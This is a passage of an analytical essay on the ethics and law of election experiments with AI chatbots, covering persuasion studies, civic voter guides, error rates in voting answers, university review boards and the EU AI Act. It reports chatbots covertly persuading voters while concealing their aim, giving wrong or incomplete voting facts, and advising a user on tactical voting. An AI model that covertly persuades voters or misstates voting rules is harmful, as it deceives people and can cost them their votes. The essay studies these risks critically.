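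In Massachusetts, people with strong views on the measure got a chatbot that argued either against those views or for cats over dogs. Supporters outnumbered opponents, so in the last week before the vote, 205 people heard the case against the measure and only 145 heard the case for it. The measure lost by hundreds of thousands of votes, so this imbalance did not matter. In a close contest, the researchers would have needed to even out the numbers.

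The researchers debriefed participants before the election so that the study would not affect real votes. They warned people not to treat the chatbot's messages as impartial advice, called voting a crucial right and suggested reliable sources. The debriefing was worthwhile but imperfect. If it came straight after the conversation, any effect that remained in October had persisted despite it. If it came only after the October follow-up, some participants may already have voted by post.

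The researchers also considered harm to people outside the study. They published the data and the chatbots' instructions but withheld the conversations and the full software, because others could use them to build more persuasive systems. A referee had asked for all the code. Publishing it would have given campaigns a tool they could use immediately, but withholding it makes the study harder to check.

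The study comes close to passing both tests. The researchers could have fixed its two clearest faults, the claim of neutrality and the case for staying at home, and still learned most of what they did.

### Bigger samples, signatures and money

Later studies tested whether larger effects are possible and whether they extend to behaviour. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss 707 political issues with chatbots. Vargiu and Nai report that the most persuasive setup moved opinions by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who had initially disagreed. It also made more factual errors.

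*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid time to prepare, but AI still moved opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than they did. It wrote 294 words per message on average, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

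Participants were poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Voters therefore cannot reliably protect themselves from an inaccurate chatbot.

Most of the effect faded. The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 rated their opinions a second time. AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A conversation in January may therefore have little influence on a vote in November, though one in late October has much less time to wear off.

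Experiments with volunteers can measure actions as well as opinions given in a questionnaire. In one of these experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more, and those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as voting reform, asylum and child poverty. To sign, participants had to go to a separate page and enter a name and email address. In the larger of two experiments, with 9,950 participants, the chatbots raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

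Changing minds and prompting action seemed to work differently in these experiments. Chatbots that supplied facts about the issue were among the best at raising support for a petition but the worst at getting people to sign it. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already agreed with the petition. Across combinations of chatbot and instructions, effects on opinion did not predict effects on signing. One experiment had only 15 combinations and the other had eight, so they could have missed a moderate link. Still, the finding is a reason not to infer votes from ratings of support.

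This study itself had a small political effect. About 8,000 people in the larger experiment talked to a persuasive chatbot, so the experiment produced roughly 1,600 extra signatures, all on the petitioners' side. Participants gave informed consent and were debriefed, but the researchers had told the chatbots not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. Lin and colleagues at least divided their participants between rival candidates.

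The eight-week experiment gives the best idea of what happens outside a single sitting. Its covert chatbots moved opinion by just one point. Secrecy may explain this, but the covert chatbots also tried to persuade people only when the topic came up, while persuasion was the whole purpose of conversations with the open chatbot. The small effect is reassuring for someone worried about hidden slant in elections, though a popular service could have even a one-point effect across millions of users.

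### What paid volunteers cannot show

Paying volunteers hides the largest difference between a study and a campaign, which is how many people engage at all. Of the 2,457 Americans who answered Lin and colleagues' opening questions, 94% finished the study, whereas in Wisconsin fewer than one in a hundred people who got a text from Defend Our Courts wrote back.

In *A framework to assess the persuasion risks large language model chatbots pose to democratic societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) separate persuasion into two parts. A voter has to *receive* a message, which here means having the conversation, and then *accept* it. Survey experiments measure acceptance but provide little evidence about receipt, because the researchers pay people to stay and read.

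Multiplying the number of people who reply by the chatbot's effect gives a more realistic estimate. In Wisconsin, 10,000 people replied to 1.1 million texts. If they had responded like the Americans who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, whose stated votes for Harris rose by 2.1 points, the campaign would have gained about 210 votes. With effects as large as those in Canada, it would have gained between 500 and 700.

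The cost per vote also depends on how many people who receive a text start a conversation. Chen and colleagues estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Suppose a text costs one cent, one text in a hundred starts a conversation, and one conversation in fifty gains a vote. Each conversation then costs $1 and each vote $50. If only one text in a thousand starts a conversation, each vote costs $500, even though the chatbot is just as persuasive.

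The people who reply may also differ from volunteers. In the American experiment, the chatbots most changed the preferences of people who supported the opposing candidate, and these people are the least likely to chat with a rival campaign's assistant. Lin and colleagues acknowledged in the *Peer Review File* that people who join survey panels and choose studies involving AI may be easier to persuade than other people. Volunteers could also be harder to persuade, since a voter who writes to a campaign with a real question may care more about the answer than someone earning a fee.

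Real voters also hear from the other side, but the volunteers talked to one chatbot for a few minutes, with no opposing chatbot to answer it. Participants in the American study did go through weeks of the actual campaign before the follow-up. Still, none of these experiments shows what happens when both parties use chatbots on the same people. The effects might cancel out, or voters might stop replying to either chatbot.

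Lin and colleagues did not measure how people voted. When a referee complained that they had not measured any real behaviour, they replied that they had relied on what people said because they were trying not to influence the election. That was their main safeguard, and it prevented them from collecting the most useful evidence.

Covert experiments have only a limited advantage in measuring real votes. Researchers can check public records to see who voted, and volunteers can give permission for this. Nobody can check whom an individual voted for, even with that person's consent. A covert experiment can only compare totals for whole areas, as the Montana researchers planned to do, which requires reaching a large share of the voters in each area. This design comes closest to measuring real votes, but its reach also makes it one of the most likely to change them.

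Secrecy also seems to matter little to persuasion. The Zurich researchers argued that people may react differently when they know they are arguing with a machine. But Lin and colleagues cited two experiments that varied whether a message or a conversation partner appeared to be human or AI, and neither found a significant difference in how far people changed their minds. Knowing about the study could still change behaviour in other ways, but a wish to please the researchers does not easily explain an effect that is still detectable months later.

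### Experiments in volunteers' daily lives

Researchers can make experiments more realistic by asking for consent and then changing something participants already use. The largest experiments of this kind took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. Meta, which owns both, worked with outside academics and invited users to join through notices in their feeds.

In one experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced some social media users' normal feeds with feeds that showed the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) reports that these users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, including more from untrustworthy sources. After three months, their political attitudes had not measurably changed.

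Even an experiment on consenting volunteers can unintentionally favour one candidate. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited about 35,000 users and randomly chose some of them to stay off one of the services for the last six weeks of the campaign. This reduced political participation, mostly online. Leaving Facebook may also have slightly reduced reported votes for Trump, though the evidence fell short of the standard the researchers had set beforehand.

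Users in these studies had agreed to take part, which avoided the main fault of Facebook's earlier turnout experiments. But the researchers were still not independent of the company. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor who observed the project as an outsider, judged the research rigorous and ethical in *Independence by permission* (2023) but did not consider the arrangement a model for others. The academics controlled what their articles said, but Meta's staff handled the raw data, and outsiders could ask only for data they knew existed. A company can also refuse such access for later studies.

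Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues found a way to experiment on a platform's feed without needing its permission. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), they recruited 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 presidential campaign and had them install a browser extension. As the volunteers scrolled, an AI model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or contempt for democratic rules, and the extension moved those posts up or down the feed.

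After ten days, seeing fewer hostile posts had made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and seeing more had made them about two points colder. There was no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans. Users were reading real posts in their own feeds, so the experiment was much closer to daily life than a questionnaire, but it was tiny compared with the electorate.

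A similar design would suit chatbots that volunteers keep for a whole campaign. If the volunteers aren't paid per conversation, the study would show how often they raise politics and when they lose interest. Its weakness is that people who install research software are probably more interested in politics, or more comfortable with technology, than most voters.

### Which questions still need a live test

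Researchers can already learn from volunteers how persuasive a chatbot is in conversation, how accurate it is, whether a label changes its effect and how quickly that effect fades. If the volunteers let them check public records, researchers can also learn whether the chatbot changes turnout. They have little excuse for studying these questions on people who haven't agreed to take part.

No new experiment is needed to find out how many voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot, because campaigns already count replies and only have to publish the numbers. The effect of the conversations is harder to measure. So few people reply that comparing everyone who got a text with everyone who didn't would reveal almost nothing.

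A live test is most useful for finding out whether people who reply to a real campaign respond the same way paid volunteers do. A campaign could randomize people once they reply, and 5,000 in each group would be just about enough to detect a two-point effect on turnout. Since these people are already in contact with the campaign, it could tell them that it is comparing two ways of answering questions. The test would not require a false identity or any extra texts.

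Undisclosed AI accounts are harder to study with consenting volunteers. Volunteers who have heard that some accounts might be machines will look for them, so the study may exaggerate how often voters notice. Getting consent in advance from a long-term panel would reduce this problem. Any remaining uncertainty seems a poor reason to lie to strangers about who is talking to them just before they vote.

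Volunteer studies are least able to show what happens when a large part of the electorate uses the same system. People discuss what a chatbot told them, journalists report on it, and rival campaigns respond. A few thousand scattered participants cannot reproduce these effects. Researchers could study them by giving a system to some whole towns and withholding it from others, but the test would have to reach so many voters that it could change who wins. They would do better to study a release that is happening anyway, by comparing places or groups that get the system at different times.

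## Whether nonpartisan AI voter tools are safe to test

Many people who would object to an unannounced test of a persuasive chatbot see little wrong with testing a voter guide or a turnout reminder. Civic tools aren't meant to help any candidate, and supporters of every party can usually agree that people should vote and understand the ballot. Withholding such a tool also does harm, because some people will miss a deadline or misread a ballot measure while researchers wait for permission. On this view, tests of civic tools should face lighter rules than tests of persuasion.

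Many voters will also use AI even if no one builds them a good guide. The day before the November 2026 midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. A guide that draws on official sources could be safer than the chatbots people already use.

### What civic tools have achieved

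One of the clearest effects on turnout came from Resistbot, a chatbot that predates ChatGPT and lets people contact their elected representatives by text message. Before Wisconsin's election in April 2019, it reminded some of its users to vote and gave them polling places and hours. *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?* (Mann, 2020) found that the reminder raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points, more than four times the effect of Facebook's message in 2010. Resistbot's own experiments in 2018 had found smaller increases. Its users had already signed up for a political service, so a reminder might raise turnout less among other people.

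Newer tools have mostly improved voters' knowledge. In October 2024, Ash and colleagues recruited 1,463 California voters to test BallotBot, their chatbot based on the state's voter guide. On questions that required reading further into the guide, people using the guide itself got 76% right, and BallotBot users scored 13.7 percentage points higher. BallotBot users were also about half as likely to be highly certain of a wrong answer. A week later, when both groups answered without help, the advantage had disappeared.

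Researchers in Toronto and New York tested a chatbot that explained parties' positions to nearly 2,900 voters under 35 who supported no party. Macdonald (2026) writes in a University of Toronto news article that the voters became about 13 points better at identifying where the parties stood on issues they cared about. The chatbot had little effect on which party they preferred or whether they intended to vote.

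Another AI guide, which used data from the nonpartisan website Ballotpedia, seems to have had wider effects. In an experiment that Stanford Impact Labs describes, 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas used either the guide or whatever source they preferred. Those who used the guide reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party. They also chose candidates whose policies were closer to their own.

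Some chatbots are designed to protect voters from false rumours. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested *prebunking*, or rebutting a false claim before people encounter it in full. In the twelve days before the 2024 presidential election, 5,432 registered voters got either a rebuttal of rumours about voter rolls or non-citizen voting, or AI-written material on other election topics. Most talked to a chatbot, while about a tenth read an article with the same content. Everyone then read two published articles that made the false claims.

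Belief in the rumours, measured from 0 to 10, was 0.32 points lower in the treatment group than in the control group, and still 0.20 points lower after the election. The plain article worked about as well as the chatbot, though too few people read it for a precise comparison. Almost a third of the people assigned to a chatbot sent it fewer than three messages.

The University of Maryland planned a test for the November 2026 midterms in Montgomery County, Maryland. *VIOLETS*, from the university's GEIS Lab, describes a chatbot that uses official election sources to answer questions. One group would use it, another would search official information, and a control group would answer questions unrelated to elections. Before the election, the lab used its *News and Impact* to announce a public demonstration and a conference talk. No results had appeared by early December, and it is unclear whether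 the trial went ahead.

The makers of all these tools except Resistbot recruited study participants or planned to, which weakens the case for relaxing the rules on consent. The makers of a neutral guide have little to hide, and people who know about the test can still learn from the guide.

### How a neutral tool can help one side

An accurate, nonpartisan message can still affect the parties differently. *Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation*, by Cao and Athey, describes an experiment that did not use AI. About 14,000 registered voters took an online survey in the two weeks before the 2022 midterms. Half of them read a message, with wording checked by election officials, which said that both parties oversee elections, so neither can change the result alone.

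The message raised the share of people who fully trusted the results by about five percentage points. It also lowered turnout by 1.4 points, according to public voting records. Most of the drop was among Republicans, 72.8% of whom voted in the treatment group, compared with 75.4% in the control group. Among Republicans who saw Democrats as less of a threat, the figures were 59.5% and 66.1%. Cao and Athey suggest that these moderates became more confident that their party would win and so felt less need to vote.

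The overall drop is barely statistically significant, and the figures for moderate Republicans come from about 1,500 people, so the true effects could be much smaller. The experiment itself probably led to about 100 fewer votes nationwide. But an election office could reasonably have sent such a message to every voter in a state. If it reached a million registered Republicans and their turnout fell by 2.6 points, 26,000 fewer of them would vote. This is a good reason to test civic messages on a small group before sending them to everyone, rather than assume they are harmless.

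The rebuttals that Linegar and colleagues tested also increased people's confidence in the national election, most among Republicans. The researchers measured beliefs but not turnout, so nobody knows whether these rebuttals had the same side effect.

Turnout tools can also widen the turnout gap between people who usually vote and people who usually don't. The political scientists Ryan Enos, Anthony Fowler and Lynn Vavreck analysed 24 turnout experiments and found that, overall, the appeals raised turnout more among people who were already likely to vote. If a reminder raises turnout from 70% to 73% among regular voters and from 30% to 31% among occasional ones, for example, the gap grows from 40 points to 42. If the regular voters are richer or older, politicians then have even more reason to attend to them.

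The people who choose to use a tool may also lean towards one party. After the first BallotBot survey, participants were free to return to their chatbot or guide. Of the roughly 100 people who returned to BallotBot, 67% were Democrats and 4% were Republicans, compared with 54% and 18% of those who didn't return. People who returned to the ordinary guide showed no such imbalance. The samples are small, but the results suggest that an AI guide open to everyone could mostly help one party's voters.

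Resistbot's users probably leaned liberal, since the service took its name from the resistance to Donald Trump. The conservative candidate won Wisconsin's April 2019 Supreme Court race by about 6,000 votes. At 1.8 extra votes per hundred people, the reminder to vote would have had to reach more than 330,000 people to reverse that result, even if every extra voter chose the liberal. The small effect, rather than the neutral wording, made the reminder very unlikely to change the outcome.

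A guide can change votes more directly by matching voters to policies. If users of the Ballotpedia guide chose candidates closer to their own views than other people did, the guide must have changed some of their choices. Suppose 100 users switch candidates after reading a guide, 60 from A to B and 40 from B to A. The gap between the candidates shifts by 40 votes in B's favor, even though the guide didn't recommend either candidate.

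The BallotBot experiment cannot rule out large effects of this kind. Its users were nine percentage points more likely than the control group to report voting for a measure that raised penalties for some theft and drug crimes. With only 240 people in that comparison, the true effect could be anywhere from a 3-point decrease to a 21-point increase.

Elections are meant to let voters switch candidates when they learn what a candidate stands for. But the makers of a voter guide still influence the match by choosing which policies to compare. The same voter might match one candidate on taxes and another on abortion, so a candidate who loses votes can fairly ask who chose the policies.

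Users can also push a neutral system into giving voting advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal voter who asked Anthropic's Claude how to stop a Republican from advancing in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of City Council member Nithya Raman. Bass and Raman both advanced, and the Republican did not. A company that tests a feature it considers informational may therefore also be testing one that advises people how to vote.

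A civic purpose makes deception less likely and an unwanted message easier to tolerate. But it does not justify looser limits on scale, because a vote gained or lost through a neutral guide counts as much as any other. Researchers should apply Slough's calculation to a voter guide as they would to a partisan chatbot.

### What happens when the answers are wrong

A voter guide that gives the wrong deadline can cause people to lose their votes. In autumn 2025, States United Democracy Center found factual errors in 6.9% of Google AI's answers to voters' questions and 8.2% of ChatGPT's. In early 2026, it found no factual errors in 402 answers, but many of the accurate answers were incomplete. When asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out declared candidates 88.9% of the time, which disadvantages the candidates it omits.

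AI models still made errors on harder questions. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 15 questions about each of ten states in June 2026, in English and Spanish. They chose the states partly because their rules had recently changed or faced legal challenges. In English, 12% of the answers were outdated or wrong, and another 16% were unclear or left out something important. In Spanish, 18% were outdated or wrong, and 55% were accurate and complete. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions, while Meta's Muse Spark did so for 61%.

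These figures are rough, because the researchers asked each question once and mostly did not use the apps that voters use. The test also showed that answers to broad questions may state a rule but leave out its exception, a weakness that simple quizzes can miss. Utah asks for four digits of identification on mail ballots, though officials can verify a voter by signature if the digits are missing. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature. Nine answers to broader questions mentioned the digits, but only four of those nine explained that a ballot could count without them.

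Some errors do much more harm than others. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that in January 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrongly answered that people could wear a "MAGA" hat to vote in Texas. Texas bans campaign clothing at polling places, but a voter who followed this advice could probably take off the hat. The other examples in this table come from the test by de la Fuente and colleagues.

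| Error | Possible harm | Can the voter recover? |
|---|---|---|
| Election Day is 4 November 2026 (it was 3 November) | Arrives a day late | No |
| Arizona voters have five business days to resolve a signature problem (they have five calendar days) | Officials reject the ballot | Not after the deadline |
| Anyone may return another person's ballot | Criminal penalties in some states | Perhaps not |
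| Witnesses to Minnesota absentee ballots must be registered voters there or notaries (any adult US citizen will do) | Gives up or looks for another witness | Yes, if corrected in time |
| No mention of provisional ballots for people without identification | Goes home without voting | Yes, before the polls close |
| Campaign hats are allowed at Texas polling places | Has to take off the hat | Yes, immediately |

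The direction of an error matters as well as its size. If a tool gives a registration deadline that is two days too early, a voter might hurry, but a deadline that is two days too late can stop them from voting. Errors also affect the result more if they mostly reach one party's supporters. Mistakes about postal voting do the most damage to the party whose voters use it more, and weak answers in Spanish put Spanish speakers at a disadvantage.

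If a guide gives 1% of its users the wrong election day and one in five of those users relies on it, about two people would miss the election in a trial with 1,000 users, compared with about 1,000 in a launch with 500,000 users. A small trial exposes fewer people but may not reveal a rare error, so developers need to check thousands of answers before any voter sees one.

### Safeguards before and during voting

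Most of these tools use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the software finds relevant passages in a chosen set of documents and gives them to the language model to use in its answer. BallotBot gave no answer in about 11% of exchanges, often because the voter guide did not contain one. Declining to answer is inconvenient but much safer than guessing a deadline.

Relying on official sources does not fully protect against wrong answers. GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini were the two most accurate models in the June 2026 test, although government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38% of Gemini's. Outdated pages can stay on official websites after the law changes. On one Pennsylvania question, all six models gave an outdated answer in at least one language because they had missed a 2025 court ruling about undated ballot envelopes.

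The VIOLETS team also planned to test the chatbot before the trial. One AI model would ask it questions and another would score its answers for accuracy from 0 to 100, and researchers would review the low-scoring answers. The team would also try to provoke the chatbot into endorsing candidates or repeating conspiracy theories. Once voters were using it, software would remove links to unapproved websites and send questions to human reviewers when the official passages were not enough to answer them. These reviewers would have to work quickly on election day because voters would need answers before the polls closed.

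Researchers must also repeat such checks whenever they change the model. The VIOLETS project page names GPT-4o-mini, but *VIOLETS System Architecture*, a diagram on a personal website, names GPT-5-nano. Good scores for one model would be weak evidence of how well the other performs.

*Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) reports an earlier experiment in which 4,293 registered voters read rebuttals of election rumours. Rebuttals written entirely by AI changed beliefs as effectively as those that people had reviewed. This does not show that human review is unnecessary, because a rebuttal that contains an error can also change beliefs.

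No check will catch everything, so researchers also need a way to correct mistakes before the polls close. VIOLETS was designed to log conversations and store participants' identifiers separately from the language model. A team with such records could find and contact everyone who got a wrong date, if it read the logs daily and had permission to get in touch. The operator of an anonymous public chatbot might have no way to reach those people. In this respect, a trial with consenting participants can be safer than an ordinary launch.

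### Whether the control group is wronged

People who believe a civic tool is helpful may worry more about those who don't receive it. Under the VIOLETS plan, some residents would answer filler questions while others got help with voting.

Assigning people to a control group does not by itself wrong them. Without the study, nobody would have had the tool, and they can still use official websites. Researchers also don't know whether a tool helps until they have tested it against a control group. Cao and Athey's reassuring message may have kept some Republicans from voting, in which case the people who did not receive it were better off as voters.

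The complaint is stronger against an election office, which should serve its residents equally, than against a professor, who has no duty to build a voter guide for a county. If the office already had a chatbot it knew was accurate and useful, it could hardly justify giving it to only half of those residents.

Taking part in a study can also leave the control group worse off. Just before the election, Linegar and colleagues had their control group read two articles containing false rumours, with no rebuttal, and belief in the rumours rose by about 0.19 points. The researchers chose not to send everyone a correction afterwards, explaining that repeating false claims can reinforce them and that their follow-up showed little sign of a broad rise in belief.

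Neither reason is convincing. The study's own treatment repeated the rumours to rebut them, and it reduced belief in them. The follow-up came after the election, too late for anyone whose vote the articles had affected. The harm was probably small, since the articles were already public and the study never presented their claims as true. Correcting the control group at once would have spoiled the later comparison, which is a real drawback, but those people could then have voted without a false belief that the study had strengthened.

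Researchers can often avoid this problem by giving the control group something useful, as the BallotBot team did with the official guide. In a study of knowledge, they can offer everyone the better tool right after the quiz. In a study of turnout, they must wait until the polls close, so they should at least give the control group the correct deadlines and the address of the official election website.

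## Who reviews election experiments, and what the law requires

Someone other than the researchers should check that an election study treats its control group fairly and is too small to change who wins. At American universities, institutional review boards do this under a federal regulation called the *Common Rule*. American companies and campaigns mostly have no such check. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act regulates some tests by companies but exempts AI systems built only for research.

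### What the Common Rule requires

The Common Rule, printed in HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), covers research on people that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or regulates. Many universities choose to apply it to all their research, but a company that pays for its own tests usually doesn't have to follow it. A few states go further. Maryland, for example, requires anyone doing research on people there to follow the rule, whoever pays.

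The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A company that compares two buttons only to improve its website can therefore argue that it isn't doing research.

Some studies are exempt. The exemption most relevant to chatbots covers brief, harmless interventions with adults who agree beforehand and whose responses the researchers record. A ten-minute conversation inside a questionnaire could qualify. A study that misleads participants about its purpose qualifies only if they agreed in advance to be misled or kept unaware. Lin and colleagues told Americans that a persuasive chatbot was neutral, and the researchers' university declared the study exempt. If the university relied on this exemption, participants should first have agreed that the researchers might mislead them.

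An experiment that texts voters without asking them doesn't fit this exemption, so a board has to review it. If the study poses minimal risk and is of a type on an official list, one experienced board member can approve it alone, though only the full board can reject it. To let the researchers go ahead without consent, the board must find that:

- the research poses no more than minimal risk to the subjects;
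- the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver;
- if they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably use anonymous data instead;
- the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare;
- the researchers will tell subjects more afterwards "whenever appropriate".

The last condition is weak, because a board can decide that telling people afterwards isn't appropriate.

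A separate provision covers studies of public benefit or service programmes that state or local officials run or approve. For these studies, a board can waive consent without finding that the risk is minimal. It is unclear whether an election office's chatbot counts as such a programme. If it does, the office could test the chatbot on residents under fewer conditions than a professor would face.

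### Why boards overlook the election result

Before approving a study, a board must find that the risks *to subjects* are reasonable compared with the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. Subjects are people whom the researchers contact, whose surroundings they manipulate, or whose identifiable private information they use. The losing candidate usually isn't a subject, and neither are most of the people the winner will govern.

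Suppose a test reaches 5,000 people in a district of 500,000 and has a 0.1% chance of changing who wins. A review board that considered the effect on the election could reason that each subject faces a 0.1% chance of getting a different representative, and call that risk minimal. The other 495,000 people face the same chance, but the board doesn't have to count them.

The Common Rule also tells boards not to consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. Boards can still consider a study's effect on the election result, because a message that changes votes does so directly, before anybody has applied the findings. But they cannot consider the harm that would follow if campaigns copied a manipulative script that an experiment discovered, even if such copying is likely. They must still count the importance of the knowledge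 in the study's favour.

The instruction is reasonable, since a board could otherwise block a study of policing or immigration because its members disliked the policies that the results might support.

Boards also have more freedom than they usually use. HHS requires them to consider the applicable law and be sensitive to community attitudes, and they may invite outside experts, who cannot vote. University officials can stop a study the board has approved but cannot allow one it has rejected. Dartmouth's board could therefore have considered whether the New Hampshire mailing might affect the primary, but no rule clearly required it to.

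### Facebook's emotional contagion study

The Common Rule's largest gap became widely known in June 2014, when Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, and his co-authors had worked on the study at Cornell University. The three wanted to know whether moods spread through what people read online.

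For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users. In one group, each post containing a positive word had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out whenever the user loaded the feed, and in another group the same was done to posts with negative words. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. Software then counted the positive and negative words in the users' own posts.

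| | Change in users' positive words | Change in users' negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer positive posts in the feed | −0.10 points | +0.04 points |
| Fewer negative posts in the feed | +0.06 points | −0.07 points |

The changes are in percentage points, so users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand. The experiment could detect such a small effect only because it had so many participants. It measured words rather than feelings, and people whose friends seem gloomy may simply hold back a cheerful post. But Kramer and colleagues pointed out that even tiny effects add up across a service of Facebook's size.

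Cornell's review board decided it didn't need to review the study, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes and the Cornell researchers had worked only with the results. Facebook was not bound by the Common Rule, so no review board examined the experiment. Kramer and colleagues treated users' agreement to Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Journalists later found that the company had not added "research" to the uses listed in that policy until four months after the experiment.

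In July 2014, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published an editorial expression of concern about an article on a Facebook experiment. The journal normally requires researchers to follow the Common Rule, but its editors accepted that Facebook had no obligation to do so. They were still concerned that the company's practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. The journal did not retract the article.

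That October, Facebook announced an internal review process. Managers would refer sensitive studies, such as those on particular groups or deeply personal subjects, to a panel of senior researchers, engineers, lawyers and privacy and policy staff. Two employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, described the process in *Evolving the IRB* (2016) and argued that a company can design a review to suit its own research instead of copying one made for universities.

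A company's internal reviewers know the product, can act quickly and can examine tests that the Common Rule would not count as research. They are also free to consider people outside the test, which could include everyone in an electorate. But they work for the company that wants the results. The Common Rule requires a university board to have at least one member with no tie to the institution and to keep records that federal officials can inspect. In its announcement, Facebook promised neither an independent member nor public decisions. A company can also weaken or abolish a review process that it created voluntarily.

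### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act took effect in stages from 2024, and an amending law changed its timetable in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the current text. Four parts of the Act matter for election tests.

*The ban on harmful manipulation* has applied since February 2025. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they aim to distort people's behaviour, or actually distort it, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. This must lead people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

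A labelled chatbot that gives honest arguments for a candidate is not banned. A chatbot that sends one party's supporters to the polls on the wrong day is probably banned, because they would lose their votes. It is less clear whether the ban covers a chatbot that wins votes by posing as a crime victim, because a changed vote may not count as a significant harm. Unlike the Common Rule's risk test, the ban expressly covers harm to other people and groups.

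The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election" or how people vote. This excludes tools whose output voters never see, such as software that plans canvassing routes. Recital 62 of the Act gives the reasons for including such systems as the risks of undue outside interference with the right to vote and of harm to democracy and the rule of law.

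Companies that supply high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep records and meet other standards. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay partly to technical standards that were not ready. A separate duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot did start in August 2026.

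The class may cover very little because it depends on what the supplier intends. European Partnership for Democracy (2026), a network of organizations that support democracy, argues that it is very difficult to place any AI application in it. A campaign's persuasive assistant clearly belongs in the class, but a general chatbot that millions of people happen to consult about an election probably doesn't, although it could affect far more votes. A turnout reminder could be included or excluded, since it is meant to influence whether people vote but not whom they choose.

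The EU AI Act exempts AI systems "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research" from all its rules, including the ban on manipulation. A university that built its own deceptive chatbot for one experiment might therefore escape the ban, though data protection law and national ethics rules would still apply. An ordinary commercial chatbot does not become exempt just because a professor uses it in a study.

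Article 60 of the EU AI Act applies to companies that want to test a high-risk AI system in the real world before releasing it. The company must write a plan that includes where the test will take place, who it will involve and how long it will last, and send it to the national authority that supervises AI products. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires explicit permission. The company must also register the test, which may run for six months and be extended once for six more.

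Participants must give informed consent after being told everything about the test that is relevant to their decision, and they can withdraw at any time. The consent requirement would be hard to meet if researchers told participants that a persuasive chatbot was neutral. People must also be able to effectively reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. A voter can disregard a chatbot's advice but cannot take back a ballot cast on that advice, so a strict authority might refuse any test that runs until election day.

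These rules have a large gap because they cover testing only before a system goes on the market. A company that has already released a chatbot does not need approval under Article 60 to compare two versions on its users. The table compares the American and European rules.

| Test | Common Rule | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| University with a federal grant texts voters, using an AI system built only for the study | Board review, but the board can waive consent | Exempt |
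| Company tries out an unreleased persuasive system on voters | Usually none | Approval, registration and consent |
| Company compares two versions of a released general chatbot | Usually none | No approval of the test |
| Campaign compares two scripts for its released assistant | Usually none | No approval of the test; high-risk duties from December 2027 |

Neither set of rules requires anyone to estimate the chance that a test will change who wins. A European testing plan would contain much of the information needed for that estimate, such as the area covered and the number of people involved, but the authority that reads it specializes in product safety and may know little about elections.

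### Political advertising in Europe

A research message may also count as political advertising under Regulation 2024/900, most of which has applied since October 2025. The regulation covers messages from political actors and any message that is "liable and designed" to influence an election or voting behaviour. Advertisers normally pay someone to spread such messages, but the definition also covers messages an organization produces and sends itself. The regulation has no general exception for academic research.

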